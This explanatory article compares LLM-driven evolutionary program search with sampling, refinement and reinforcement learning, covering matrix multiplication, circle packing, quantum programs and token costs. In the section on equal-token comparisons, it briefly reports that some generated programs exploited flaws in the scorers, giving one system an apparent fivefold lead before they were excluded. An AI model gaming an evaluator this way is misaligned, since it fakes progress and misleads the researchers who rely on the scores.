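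Two other kinds of result for 4 × 4 matrices have counts below 48 but aren't directly comparable. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, found an algorithm with 47 multiplications that is valid only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Some older algorithms use fewer than 49 multiplications but don't correspond to a sum of simple tensors. They typically rely on *xy* equalling *yx*, which is true of numbers but not of matrix blocks, so they can't be applied recursively.

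### Surveys of many problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems in analysis, combinatorics, number theory and geometry, where the goal is to find the best object by some numerical measure. AlphaEvolve equalled the best known object on about 75 percent of them and found a better one on about 20 percent. It started each time from a simple or random object, so it had to rediscover the published records before it could beat them. Many of the records it equalled are probably optimal and so can't be beaten. The team chose the problems, and all of them had a numerical score to improve, so these percentages don't apply to open problems in general.

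The improvements vary widely in size. One problem is to fit a set of hexagons inside the smallest possible larger hexagon, and the side length needed fell from 4.000 to 3.942. Another is to arrange points so that the largest distance between any two is as small as possible relative to the smallest, and the measure fell only from 12.890 to 12.889.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, extended the list to 67 problems to add breadth, difficulty and importance. Preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours. The results were similar to the earlier ones, in that the method matched the best known result on most problems and improved on it for several.

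The most useful discoveries were those that people or other systems could generalise. For example, a Kakeya set in finite geometry is a set of points that contains a line in every direction, and AlphaEvolve found a general construction for such sets that uses few points. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, then proved the construction correct and derived a formula for its size. Another system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Constructions for two related problems, on Nikodym sets and the arithmetic Kakeya problem, each led Tao to write a new paper.

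AlphaEvolve's failures mostly came from how the method works. It struggled when the score didn't rise smoothly as the object improved, and it fell short of the best known result on several problems. Georgiev and colleagues say that experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of its improvements. They found AlphaEvolve most effective across large groups of loosely related problems, such as packing, where a specialist would otherwise have to set up each case separately.

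### How much came from people

For some matrix sizes, Novikov and colleagues got better results by building their own ideas into the seed program. It is hard to tell from a broad survey how much of a gain comes from such help, but a later project allows a rough estimate.

*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the upper limit on the matrix multiplication exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177. The exponent is the lowest power of *n* that describes how the number of operations needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices grows as *n* increases. The earlier limit, already far below any obtained from 4 × 4 blocks, came from indirect methods, which reduce the question to a large numerical optimisation problem in which every valid solution proves a limit. The team first reformulated this problem so that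 they could use about 7 million adjustable numbers instead of 25,000, and designed a new optimiser for it. These changes lowered the limit by 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then improved the optimiser, which brought the total reduction to 0.000162, so about 60 percent of the reduction came before evolution began.

The record of 2.371177 lasted about two months. In October 2026 OpenAI lowered the exponent to 9/4 (2.25) with a machine-generated proof, which Shpilka (2026) explains in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On November 24 the company released a preprint arguing that the exponent is exactly 9/4, so no method could lower it further. A computer has checked only part of that proof, as Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The drop from 2.371177 to 2.25 is about 750 times as large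 as the previous one. AlphaEvolve had been tuning the numerical part of an existing argument, which could not have produced the new argument behind OpenAI's result.

### The record for 26 circles

The 26-circle problem has had a whole series of records.

| System | Sum of radii | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Best before AlphaEvolve | 2.6340 | |
| AlphaEvolve | 2.635863 | 0.0019 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 2.6359828 | 0.00012 |
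| ThetaEvolve | 2.63598308 | 0.0000003 |
| Hill Sampling | 2.635983085 | 0.000000005 |

AlphaEvolve improved the sum of the radii by about 0.07 percent. The three later systems together added less than a tenth of that gain, almost all of it from ShinkaEvolve. The last gain is so small that the evaluator's tolerance for overlaps matters. If an evaluator allowed every radius to be one billionth too large, the sum would rise by 26 billionths, about five times the difference between the last two rows.

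Several systems with different designs have reached nearly the same result on the circle-packing problem, so they have probably found the same layout, and it may well be the best one. The remaining improvements seem to come from more exact arithmetic rather than new ideas about where to put the circles. A higher record is now poor evidence that one search procedure is better than another. It is more informative to compare how much compute each system needs to reach 2.63598 and how reliably it gets there.

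### Ten records for $28

Larger numbers of circles left more room for improvement. Packomania, a database that Eckard Specht has maintained since 1998, lists the best known packings for each number. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) improved ten of its records for between 101 and 114 circles, by 2.4 to 5.4 percent, and all ten were accepted into the database. The work took one night on a home computer and cost $27.72 in calls to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

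The seed program had already beaten all ten records before the model made any edits. The edits then raised the total over all 12 sizes tested from 59.39 to 59.98, about 1 percent. Nearly all of that gain came from the first five rounds, which cost $4.96. The other nine cost $22.76 and added about 0.02. The system set no record on the two smaller sizes, 26 and 32 circles, where other people had searched much harder.

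The old records were also weak. Those for 102, 103, 105 and 106 circles were all lower than the one for 101, although adding tiny circles to the gaps in the 101-circle packing would have beaten them. Sander's system kept only one current program, with a list of recent ideas and their results. It had no archive from which to draw different parents, so it refined that one program through repeated revision. The ten packings are real improvements and evidence that a decent solver can beat neglected records, but they provide very little evidence about evolutionary search.

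### Constructions and impossibility proofs

In a May 2026 review, Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve has helped solve some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and has improved lower bounds for Ramsey numbers and the travelling salesman problem. The term "lower bound" means something different in each of the last two cases.

Ramsey numbers measure how large a network can get before some pattern becomes unavoidable. For example, if five points are joined in red to form a pentagon and all other pairs are joined in blue, no three points have all their connections in the same colour. This one drawing proves that five points are too few to force a single-coloured triangle. Six points are enough, but proving that means covering all 32,768 ways of colouring the connections between them, either one by one or with a general argument.

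Evolutionary search is suited to finding objects that a computer can check, such as a colouring that proves an improved lower bound for a larger Ramsey number. The algorithm with 48 multiplications proves that 48 are enough, but leaves open whether 47 would do. A packing of 26 circles proves that its sum of radii is possible, but failing to find a better packing doesn't prove that none exists. A single object can settle a question if it is a counterexample to a conjecture. Tao values AlphaEvolve partly because it lets mathematicians quickly test whether a proposed inequality is false before they try to prove it.

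The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places. The new lower bound limits how close to the shortest trip any fast algorithm can be guaranteed to get, on the standard assumption that the hardest problems of this type have no fast exact solution. Such a limit seems impossible to prove by search, since it applies to every possible algorithm.

To show that a problem is hard, mathematicians translate another hard problem into it using a small structure called a gadget. A better gadget gives a stronger theorem. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes how AlphaEvolve found gadgets for MAX-*k*-CUT, the problem of dividing a network into *k* groups so that as many connections as possible run between groups. These gadgets were far more complex than the ones people had found by hand. Once a gadget has been checked, existing theory turns it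 into a statement about all networks, so the search only has to find the gadget.

### Quantum programs and teams of agents

The most useful quantum programs can't be tested by running them, because the machines they need don't exist yet and ordinary computers can't simulate programs that use thousands of qubits, the basic units of quantum memory. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the test run with a proof. A researcher specifies in Lean what the program must do and how to count the resources it uses. Agents running on Google's Gemini 4 then write the program, a proof that it is correct and a proof of how many resources it uses. A separate checker accepts or rejects the program and both proofs together.

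A proof checker returns only yes or no, which usually leaves a search without a graded score to improve. Here, the search can score correct quantum programs by the resources they need. The main measure is the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, a type of operation that requires many resources on error-corrected machines. Compared with the strongest earlier designs, the agents reduced this measure by a factor of 11.8 for a simulation used in fusion research, 8.2 for one in photochemistry and 2.5 for a model of an enzyme that breaks down medicines. All three programs still need far more resources than the first error-corrected quantum computers are likely to have.

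The largest gain, a factor of 290, was for computing the arcsine function, and it came mostly from tests rather than proofs. If the program uses only a restricted set of operations, an ordinary computer can test it in seconds. The agents used such tests to reduce the cost from more than 108 million to 415,000, a factor of about 260. They then switched to proofs, which allowed other operations and lowered the cost by another 11 percent.

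The agent teams' search is evolutionary in the broad sense that good programs become material for better ones. A shared wiki stores the best verified program for each problem, and new teams can start from it, so later programs often descend from the best earlier ones. But there are no fixed rules for choosing parents, building prompts or preserving variety. Each researcher set up a team in their own way, from a single agent to a hierarchy with specialists for parts of the program. The wiki also holds reusable pieces of proof and notes on ideas that failed, and teams criticise one another's unproved ideas at scheduled online conferences. Shirobokov and colleagues contrast this arrangement with single search loops such as AlphaEvolve. The agents make most of the decisions that AlphaEvolve leaves to its search procedure.

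In the photochemistry problem, the lead passed between teams eight times, and the final program combines techniques from three teams. Averaged over the three scientific problems, 61 percent of the cost reduction came from the improving team's own ideas, 24 percent from conferences and 15 percent from other teams' work on the wiki. The combined share from conferences and the wiki ranged from 13 percent in the fusion problem to 63 percent in the enzyme problem. These figures show where each idea first appeared. They don't measure how much the exchange between teams added, because a single team with the whole budget might have come up with many of the same ideas.

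## Does evolution beat simpler searches at the same cost?

The two main alternatives to evolution are independent sampling and refinement. Refinement repeatedly revises one program using its test results and keeps no archive. Because refinement also builds on earlier successes, an archive is worth keeping only if it adds some further benefit.

### AlphaEvolve without its parts

Novikov and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much worse it gets. They tested two problems, the search for matrix multiplication algorithms and the kissing number problem, which asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In the version without evolution, the model received the same seed program every time, so no edit could build on an earlier one. Another version left the background material out of the prompts. On matrix multiplication,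 they also tried removing the instructions the model writes for itself, using only a small model, and letting the model rewrite only the quantity the program minimises.

Every removal made the results worse, and Novikov and colleagues call each loss significant. They published the results as curves, based on three runs per setting, with compute shown as a percentage of a budget. Readers can therefore compare the versions at equal compute, but can't see how many tokens or dollars were spent.

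AlphaEvolve does worse without evolution because the model always starts from the seed program and has to make every change in one reply. The matrix multiplication program that AlphaEvolve found needed 15 successive edits. But repeatedly refining a single program can also produce 15 successive edits. The ablation is therefore good evidence that building on earlier programs helps, but it doesn't show whether a search needs an archive to do so.

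### What a candidate program costs

Most papers compare searches by the number of candidate programs they test. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens each candidate used. Evolution used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens per candidate, depending on the task and the search procedure, while independent sampling used between 4,000 and 6,000.

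Most of the difference comes from prompt length. An evolutionary prompt contains the parent program and part of the archive, and both tend to grow during a run, while a sampling prompt contains only the task description. Evolution also needs 1.3 to 1.8 model calls per candidate on average, because some replies fail and some calls produce advice for the search instead of a program.

The average candidate used about 23,000 tokens under OpenEvolve, 27,000 under EvoX and 34,000 under AdaEvolve. If each procedure generates the same number of candidates, AdaEvolve therefore uses about one and a half times as many tokens as OpenEvolve. Matching the number of model calls instead does little to correct this, because calls also differ in length.

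Evolution uses an average of about 28,000 tokens per candidate, so with 28 million tokens it can test 1,000 candidates, enough for five runs of 200 rounds. Sampling uses about 4,900 tokens per program, so it can test about 5,700 programs with the same number of tokens. If a paper compares 1,000 candidates with 1,000 samples, sampling uses only about 5 million of its 28 million tokens.

### Evolution and sampling with the same tokens

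Oved and colleagues then used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to compare evolution with sampling at equal token budgets. They ran each of the three evolutionary procedures 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 rounds per run, for 600 runs in all. For sampling, the model wrote 8,000 programs per task from the description alone. Two of the tasks were the 26-circle problem and the Heilbronn triangle problem, which involves spreading points out inside a triangle. The other three came from computer systems research: Prism, the transaction problem, and Cloudcast, where a program plans cheap routes for sending data to several places.

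The team had logged the tokens used by every call, so they could calculate each run's best score after any number of tokens. For each token budget, they split the tokens across the number of runs that gave evolution the best expected score. A user wouldn't know that number in advance, so this choice slightly favors evolution. They also excluded programs that had exploited flaws in the scorers, one of which had given AdaEvolve an apparent fivefold lead on the transaction problem.

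The table gives the range over the three procedures for each task.

| Task | Cost of a candidate, in samples | Evolution's lead at equal candidates | Evolution's lead at equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle | 6.0 | 31 to 33% | 23 to 28% |
| Cloudcast | 5.8 | 2 to 6% | −1 to 5% |
| Circle packing | 4.6 | 2 to 4% | 1 to 4% |
| Transactions | 7.2 | 3 to 4% | 2 to 4% |
| Prism | 4.8 | 0% | 0% |

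With the same number of tokens, evolution led by 5 percent or less on 12 of the 15 pairs and by 23 to 28 percent on the three Heilbronn pairs.

Measuring cost in money instead of number of candidates reduced evolution's average lead only from 9 percent to 7 percent, although sampling got about six times as many attempts. By then, extra samples improved the results very little. The last doubling of their number did not raise the best score on circle packing, and raised it by less than half a percent on Prism and the transaction problem and by 3.6 percent on Cloudcast. Once the cheating programs were removed, evolution's lead at equal numbers of candidates was already small on four of the five tasks.

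A small percentage lead can still matter. On circle packing, a 4 percent lead means that evolution reaches a total radius of 2.63 while sampling stops at about 2.53. AlphaEvolve improved on the earlier record by only 0.07 percent. With this model, sampling could save money for someone who needs a decent packing, but not for someone who wants a record.

### Why the Heilbronn problem is different

In the version of the Heilbronn problem that AlphaEvolve made popular, the program places 11 points in a triangle. Every three points form a smaller triangle, making 165 in total, and the score is the area of the smallest one. Moving one point changes 45 of these triangles. An edit that enlarges the smallest triangle can easily shrink another, so a good layout takes many small corrections.

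Oved and colleagues give much the same explanation. They say the problem leaves room for a long series of improvements, so editing a good program keeps helping, while on the other four tasks a fresh sample is almost as good and much cheaper.

Failed programs may also be part of the reason. The team repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. For circle packing, 5,988 of 8,000 independent samples were valid programs, but for Heilbronn only 1,612 of 8,000 were. A search that edits a working program can avoid some of these failures. Evolution's lead with Haiku was 17 to 26 percent on Heilbronn and 1 to 7 percent on circle packing, close to the results with GPT-5 mini.

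The benefit of evolution depends on the model as well as the problem, so a test with one model is a poor guide to results with another. With a third model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution beat the simpler searches by an average of 30 percent on the three systems tasks and by 53 to 59 percent on Cloudcast, again at equal token budgets. With GPT-5 mini, evolution and the simpler searches had been roughly level on Cloudcast.

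### Nine mathematical bounds at $20 each

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared searches on a budget of $20 each per problem. They used nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, and the goal in each is to find a better bound on a mathematical quantity. All the searches used Gemini 2.5 models. ShinkaEvolve completed 500 to 800 rounds for $20.

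The two baselines were independent sampling and a method called sequential conditioned sampling. In the second, the model first writes 20 programs. For each program in the next batch of 20, the prompt includes three programs from the previous batch, chosen at random from those that ran without errors. After ten batches, the search restarts from scratch. This method builds on earlier programs but never uses their scores to choose among them.

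Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on five. Sequential conditioned sampling won on four, tied on two and lost on three. Because of the cost, Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so a second run could easily reverse a few of these results. But if ShinkaEvolve had a large general advantage, it should have won more often.

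On the Heilbronn problem, independent sampling reached 0.0334, ShinkaEvolve reached 0.0356, and sequential conditioned sampling reached 0.0365, matching AlphaEvolve. As in the token comparison, independent sampling did worst. This suggests that seeing earlier working programs helps even when the search doesn't favour the high scorers, although one result is thin evidence.

ShinkaEvolve and the two baselines sometimes fell far short of AlphaEvolve. For the kissing number in 11 dimensions, ShinkaEvolve reached 402 spheres and the baselines 438 each, while AlphaEvolve had found an arrangement of 593. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown, but Gideoni and colleagues think it was probably much larger. AlphaEvolve also had more help from experts.

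### Hints and better formulations

Differences in prompts can be mistaken for differences between search procedures. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes advice, such as placing larger circles in the middle of the square, and names an optimiser that the program could use. With this prompt, ShinkaEvolve found its best known packing in all three runs. When Gideoni and colleagues replaced it with a prompt that only stated the problem, ShinkaEvolve found that packing in one of three runs.

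Three runs each are too few to establish the size of the effect, but the result is a good reason to give every search the same prompt. Even a shared prompt may not be entirely fair, because the hints slightly lowered both baselines' scores, from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for sequential conditioned sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct that system's typical mistakes.

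The way people formulate a problem can matter more than the prompt or the search procedure. One of the nine problems, the uncertainty inequality, concerns how tightly a function and its Fourier transform (its description in terms of frequencies) can both be confined. Each valid function gives an upper bound on a constant, and smaller bounds are better. The usual approach builds the function from four standard polynomials and searches for the best weights. Using this approach, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all lowered the published bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521.

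Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight polynomials and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, all three searches reached a bound of 0.3482. The reformulation improved the bound about twenty times as much as the search had.

They conclude that the search space limits how good a result can be, and that simple and complex searches reach that limit about equally well. That seems right for this problem, but its original formulation had only three numbers to adjust, so almost any competent search could be expected to find the best values. The kissing number problem better tests whether search procedures differ on hard problems, and none of the $20 searches came near the known result on it.

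### Refinement and archives on contest problems

Gideoni and colleagues also tried ten programming contest problems, allowing each search 50 programs per problem. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of them. In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison on all 40 problems in ALE-Bench, a benchmark made from past contests on the Japanese competition site AtCoder. These problems have no known exact solution, so a program earns points for the quality of its answers, such as the patrol route it plans for a car with a camera.

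Each search had a budget of 600,000 tokens per problem, which cost about four dollars with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. It started from the problem statement and received results on five public test cases, while hidden cases determined the final score. Xu and colleagues counted every call against the budget, including those that didn't produce a program, and published their predictions along with the outcomes.

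In their version of refinement, each attempt lasts six turns. The model writes a program from the problem statement, sees the scores and error messages, and revises it. The prompt contains at most two programs, the best from the current attempt and the latest if it scored worse. Each new attempt starts again from the problem statement. The team's own method, FlashEvolve, adds a few rules. Its later attempts usually start from the best program found so far and stop when they no longer improve it. After a failed attempt, the search restarts with a different algorithm.

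For comparison, the team adapted ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve to this test. They also ran AIDE, an agent that grows a tree of drafts and keeps expanding the best one.

| Search | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement, six turns per attempt | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 1,542 |
| Refinement in one long chain | 36 | 1,458 |
| AIDE | 47 | 1,429 |
| Independent sampling | 96 | 1,426 |
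| ShinkaEvolve port | 27 | 1,402 |

Refinement in short attempts scored 133 points more than independent sampling and 158 more than the ShinkaEvolve port, which it beat on 32 of the 40 problems. In a separate batch with 50 public cases and more lenient scoring, it beat the OpenEvolve port by 207 points.

Each program took about 6,000 tokens under sampling, 11,000 under refinement and 22,000 under the port. Programs from the archive took up almost half of the port's prompts for new programs. But the higher token use explains only part of the port's low score, because the port also got less improvement from each program. In another batch, Xu and colleagues gave the port twice the budget, enough to test 47 programs to FlashEvolve's 39, and it still scored 108 points less.

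The details in the feedback seem to matter for refinement. When a program failed some of the public cases, the next turn produced a fully valid program 52 percent of the time with detailed feedback, and 36 percent of the time when Xu and colleagues reduced the feedback to the number of valid cases and the total score. The final scores fell too, but not by enough to rule out chance.

Starting new attempts from the best program brought no clear gain. In a direct test with five runs of each version, it raised the average score by 41 points, but the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect was about 47. It may help a little, though most of FlashEvolve's advantage over the port and sampling comes from refinement, whether or not it starts from the best program.

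Refinement's lead over sampling was smaller or absent in two other tests. On ten contests held after the model's knowledge cutoff, sampling scored 75.2, refinement 73.2 and the port 62.1. When the team repeated the ALE-Bench test with Gemini 3 Flash, refinement scored 1,868 and sampling 1,843. The evidence that refinement beats this port is therefore more consistent than the evidence that it beats independent sampling.

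### Many short runs or a few long ones

Even with the procedure fixed, a user has to choose between a few long runs and many short ones. For example, a user could split 800 candidates into four runs of 200 rounds or 40 runs of 20. Longer runs allow more successive edits, while more runs give more chances of a good start.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, compared a few long runs with many short ones for the same three procedures and five tasks. With about 800 candidates on Prism, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 rounds, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 rounds. No single split was best for all the tasks either.

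The number of runs can also change which procedure looks best. On Heilbronn, the expected score from a single run was 0.0304 for AdaEvolve and 0.0296 for EvoX. With the best of 40 runs, EvoX led by 0.0352 to 0.0350. These differences are small compared with the gain from extra runs, which was 19 percent for EvoX. If a paper compares one run of a new system with the best of several runs of an old one, or the reverse, the difference it reports may come mostly from the number of runs.

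Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, studied the split in a simpler search that always edits the best program so far. With *C* calls to the model, it runs for *T* rounds and writes *N* candidates in each, so that *C* = *T* × *N*. A single round is independent sampling, and *N* = 1 means refining one program all the way. They scaled the scores so that the best published result equals 1, and fitted this formula to the distance between the average score *V* and 1:

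log(1 − *V*) = β₀ + *a* log *T* + *b* log *N* + *c* log *T* log *N*

The terms with *a* and *b* measure how much extra rounds and extra candidates help separately, and the last term measures how much each adds to the benefit of the other. For a fixed budget, the product log *T* log *N* is largest when *T* and *N* are equal, so a strongly negative *c* favours a balance between them. When *c* is close to zero, the best choice lies near one of the two extremes.

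Based on the fitted numbers, the best way to split 512 calls to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, is about 160 rounds of three candidates for circle packing and about 15 rounds of 33 for a problem about spreading out 16 points. Xing and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how often the model comes up with the right type of algorithm. If it rarely does, the search should try many candidates before it starts improving one.

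They also compared the best split with independent sampling. At 128 calls, the best split scored 0.12 higher on circle packing and 0.10 higher on the 16-point problem. They chose it after seeing the results, so a user who has to guess the split in advance would gain less. At 512 calls, the gain on the 16-point problem had shrunk to 0.016 because sampling had nearly caught up. This search uses no archive and only edits the best program, so these gains come from building on successful programs.

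### Thirty search procedures

In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of an evolutionary system help by starting with a simple rule, editing the best program, and adding components one at a time. (Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) used this rule in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* to set the latest circle-packing record.) One series of additions led to OpenEvolve and the other to a form of tree search. They tested 30 procedures on three mathematical problems with four open models, using more than 3.1 million candidate programs.

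No procedure was significantly better than the simple rule across the 12 combinations of model and problem. The most promising one edits the best program 80 percent of the time and otherwise edits an earlier program chosen at random. If it had been the only procedure tested, its advantage would have been statistically significant (*p* = 0.023). But with 30 procedures tested, one was quite likely to do this well by luck, and correcting for this raised the *p*-value to 0.678.

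The full versions of OpenEvolve ranked last. Gupta and colleagues gave every procedure the same number of candidates rather than the same number of tokens, which should have helped OpenEvolve because its prompts are longer. With equal token budgets, it would probably have done even worse.

The experiment can't show that all the procedures are equally good, because each had only five runs per combination and some did clearly better on particular combinations. Tree search, for example, helped mainly on Heilbronn. The models were also fairly small (3 to 120 billion weights), and a stronger model might make better use of the examples in a long prompt.

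Gupta and colleagues suggest choosing the procedure while the search is running. On most combinations, a run's score at the halfway point was a good guide to its final rank. Their best schedule starts 12 runs with different procedures, keeps five after a quarter of the rounds, two after half and one after three quarters. This takes as many rounds as five full runs. Its average score was 85.75 percent, compared with 84.35 percent for the simple rule.

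The gain is modest and uneven. On Heilbronn, the schedule raised the smallest model's score from 24.5 to 35.1 percent but lowered the next smallest model's from 56.1 to 52.4 percent. The comparison strategies all completed every run, so dropping weak runs of the simple rule might have brought some of the same benefit without changing the procedure itself.

### What defenders of evolution can reply

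These experiments arguably stopped too early. In the token comparison, evolution's scores were still rising at the largest budget, while sampling had almost stopped improving. The number of available samples limited that budget, so Oved and colleagues used only about a fifth of their evolutionary data. They say their figures understate evolution's lead. This is a good argument against sampling, especially for anyone who wants to set a record and can pay for a long search.

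This argument is weaker against refinement, which also keeps improving with a larger budget. The ShinkaEvolve port gained 54 points when Xu and colleagues raised its budget from 600,000 to 1.2 million tokens. On ten of the same problems, FlashEvolve gained 45 points from the same increase. Gideoni and colleagues also mention a later project on mathematical proofs, in which a very simple search was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

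Another objection is that Xu and colleagues' port of ShinkaEvolve may be worse than the original. It used one model where ShinkaEvolve normally uses several, and a cruder method of detecting similar programs. The port also had to use part of its budget to write its own starting program, which took 279,000 tokens on one problem. ShinkaEvolve's published results on ALE-Bench started from programs that another agent had already written. The port's low score is therefore better evidence of how the method performs when starting from nothing on a four-dollar budget than of how ShinkaEvolve performs at its best.

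This objection doesn't apply to the $20 comparison, which used ShinkaEvolve itself. Gideoni did part of the work as an intern at Sakana AI, which built the system, and one of ShinkaEvolve's developers helped with the runs. The team also changed some settings in ShinkaEvolve's favour, because it wasn't competitive with the baselines with the default ones.

None of these experiments ran AlphaEvolve. Google's system may have a better archive or better prompts than the open imitations, and its results on the kissing number and some other problems remain well ahead of those from simpler searches. Measuring how much of that lead comes from evolution would require giving refinement the same models, expert help and budget. Google's ablations compared AlphaEvolve with a version that never built on its successes, which is much easier to beat than refinement.

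### When is an archive worth its tokens?

A search can use an archive in two ways. It can choose a parent from the archive, which adds almost nothing to the cost because the prompt has to contain a parent anyway. It can also copy extra programs into the prompt as examples, which raises the cost of every call. The most promising procedure in Gupta and colleagues' experiment needed the archive only for choosing parents, and it returned to an old program one time in five. It makes sense to try this first when a search stalls.

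Examples add less to the cost of a candidate when programs are short, as FunSearch's were. When programs are several hundred lines long, examples can double that cost. The candidate then has to yield roughly twice as much improvement as a plain revision to be worth it, and candidates from the ShinkaEvolve port yielded less than that.

The price of testing matters here too, as it does when choosing a model. At about four dollars for 600,000 tokens, a candidate from the port cost roughly 15 cents and one from refinement 7 cents. If a test takes a second on an ordinary processor, the search can try about twice as many programs for the same money with the cheaper prompt. If each test costs $10, the extra 8 cents are less than 1 percent of the total, so examples are worth including even if they improve the candidates only slightly.

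An archive can also keep a search from getting stuck on a bad program. On one ALE-Bench problem, FlashEvolve scored zero in 9 of 18 runs. In each of those nine, the first program it kept and all later ones failed every public case. Because they tied, the first remained the "best" and the search kept returning to it. An archive would have offered other parents, though on this problem they might have been just as bad. Restarting refinement from the problem statement was a less expensive way to avoid getting stuck, and it averaged 1,433 points on the same problem. An archive is better than a fresh start when a good program takes many edits to reach, because a fresh start has to repeat them all.

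## How does it compare with reinforcement learning in compute and results?

All the searches compared so far leave the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning uses compute to change the model, so that later problems take fewer attempts. A lab that trains a general reasoning model does the training once and keeps the gain in the weights. Someone who searches with a frozen model has to run a new search for each problem, but can start immediately with a model that another company has trained.

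### Average reward and best result

The two methods also maximise different quantities. Let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the score of answer *y* to problem *x*, and let *θ* be the model's weights. Training looks for the weights that maximise

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)],

where E means the average, *x* is a problem drawn from a large collection, and *y* is an answer that the model with weights *θ* writes to it. Search keeps *θ* and *x* fixed. It writes *n* candidates, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, and tries to maximise

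E[max(*r*(*x*, *y*₁), …, *r*(*x*, *y*ₙ))].

The only things it can vary are the prompts and the number of candidates.

Suppose one model scores 60 on every attempt, and another scores 95 on one attempt in ten and 20 on the rest. The second model averages only 27.5, so it is much worse by the training objective. But in 50 independent attempts it has a 99.5 percent chance of scoring 95 at least once, so it is the better model to search with.

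Reinforcement learning can exploit rare successes too. Training the second model with it would make the answers that scored 95 more common and raise the average. But this works only if such answers occur reasonably often during training. If only one attempt in a million succeeds, a training run may never produce a success, and one success among millions of failures changes the weights very little. A search needs to find the answer only once, so it suits people who want a single record-breaking object.

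### How many problems pay for the training?

Suppose training costs *T*, a search costs *s* per problem, and an answer from the trained model costs *a*. For *N* problems, searching costs *sN* and training costs *T* + *aN*. The two are equal when

*N* = *T* / (*s* − *a*).

If training costs $100,000, a search costs $20 per problem and an answer from the trained model costs $1, training saves $19 per problem. It pays for itself after about 5,300 problems. The break-even point is sensitive to these made-up figures. If the trained model needs ten attempts at $1 each, the saving falls to $10 per problem and the break-even point rises to 10,000 problems.

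Expensive tests favor training. Suppose the $20 search tests 500 candidates and each test costs 10 cents. The search now costs $70 and a single answer from the trained model costs $1.10, so training pays for itself after about 1,450 problems.

The formula assumes that both methods give equally good answers, which may be close to true for ordinary programming tasks. But when the goal is to set a mathematical record, a single answer from a trained model may never match the result of a long search. In that case, training cannot replace search, however many problems the model is used on.

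DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, put the cost of the reinforcement learning for its R1 reasoning model at about $294,000, excluding the base model. The table shows that figure divided by the cost of each of several searches described earlier.

| Search | Cost | Searches for $294,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One contest problem, 600,000 tokens | $4 | 73,500 |
| One mathematical bound | $20 | 14,700 |
| Sander's night of circle packing | $27.72 | 10,600 |
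| Two million FunSearch programs | $800 to $1,400 | 210 to 370 |

R1 came out in January 2025, so its cost is a poor guide to what leading labs spend on training now. Only part of that cost should be attributed to problems of this kind, because people also use the model to write software and answer questions. Most users of evolutionary search rent a trained model, at a price per token that covers whatever share of the training cost the seller wants to recover. They only have to compare the cost of a search with the cost of asking the model directly.

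### Evolving prompts instead of training weights

The best-known direct comparison is *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which tested an evolutionary search for better prompts, rather than programs, against GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model makes several attempts at each question, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely.

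GEPA keeps a pool of prompts. In each round it picks one, runs the system on a few training questions, and collects the model's reasoning, the scores and any error messages. A language model uses this material to identify what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same few questions, GEPA tests it on a validation set and adds it to the pool.

To choose which prompt to rewrite, GEPA finds the best score any prompt has achieved on each validation question. It keeps only prompts with the best score on at least one question, and drops those that another prompt matches or beats on every question. Among the rest, prompts with the best score on more questions are more likely to be chosen. A prompt with a mediocre average can still be chosen if it solves a few questions that the others fail.

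Agrawal and colleagues used Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on six tasks. HotpotQA requires finding several documents to answer a question, and HoVer requires finding several to check a claim. PUPA involves passing work to another model without revealing private information, and IFBench tests whether a model follows instructions. The other two are mathematics tests. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts, or complete scored attempts, on each task.

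| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
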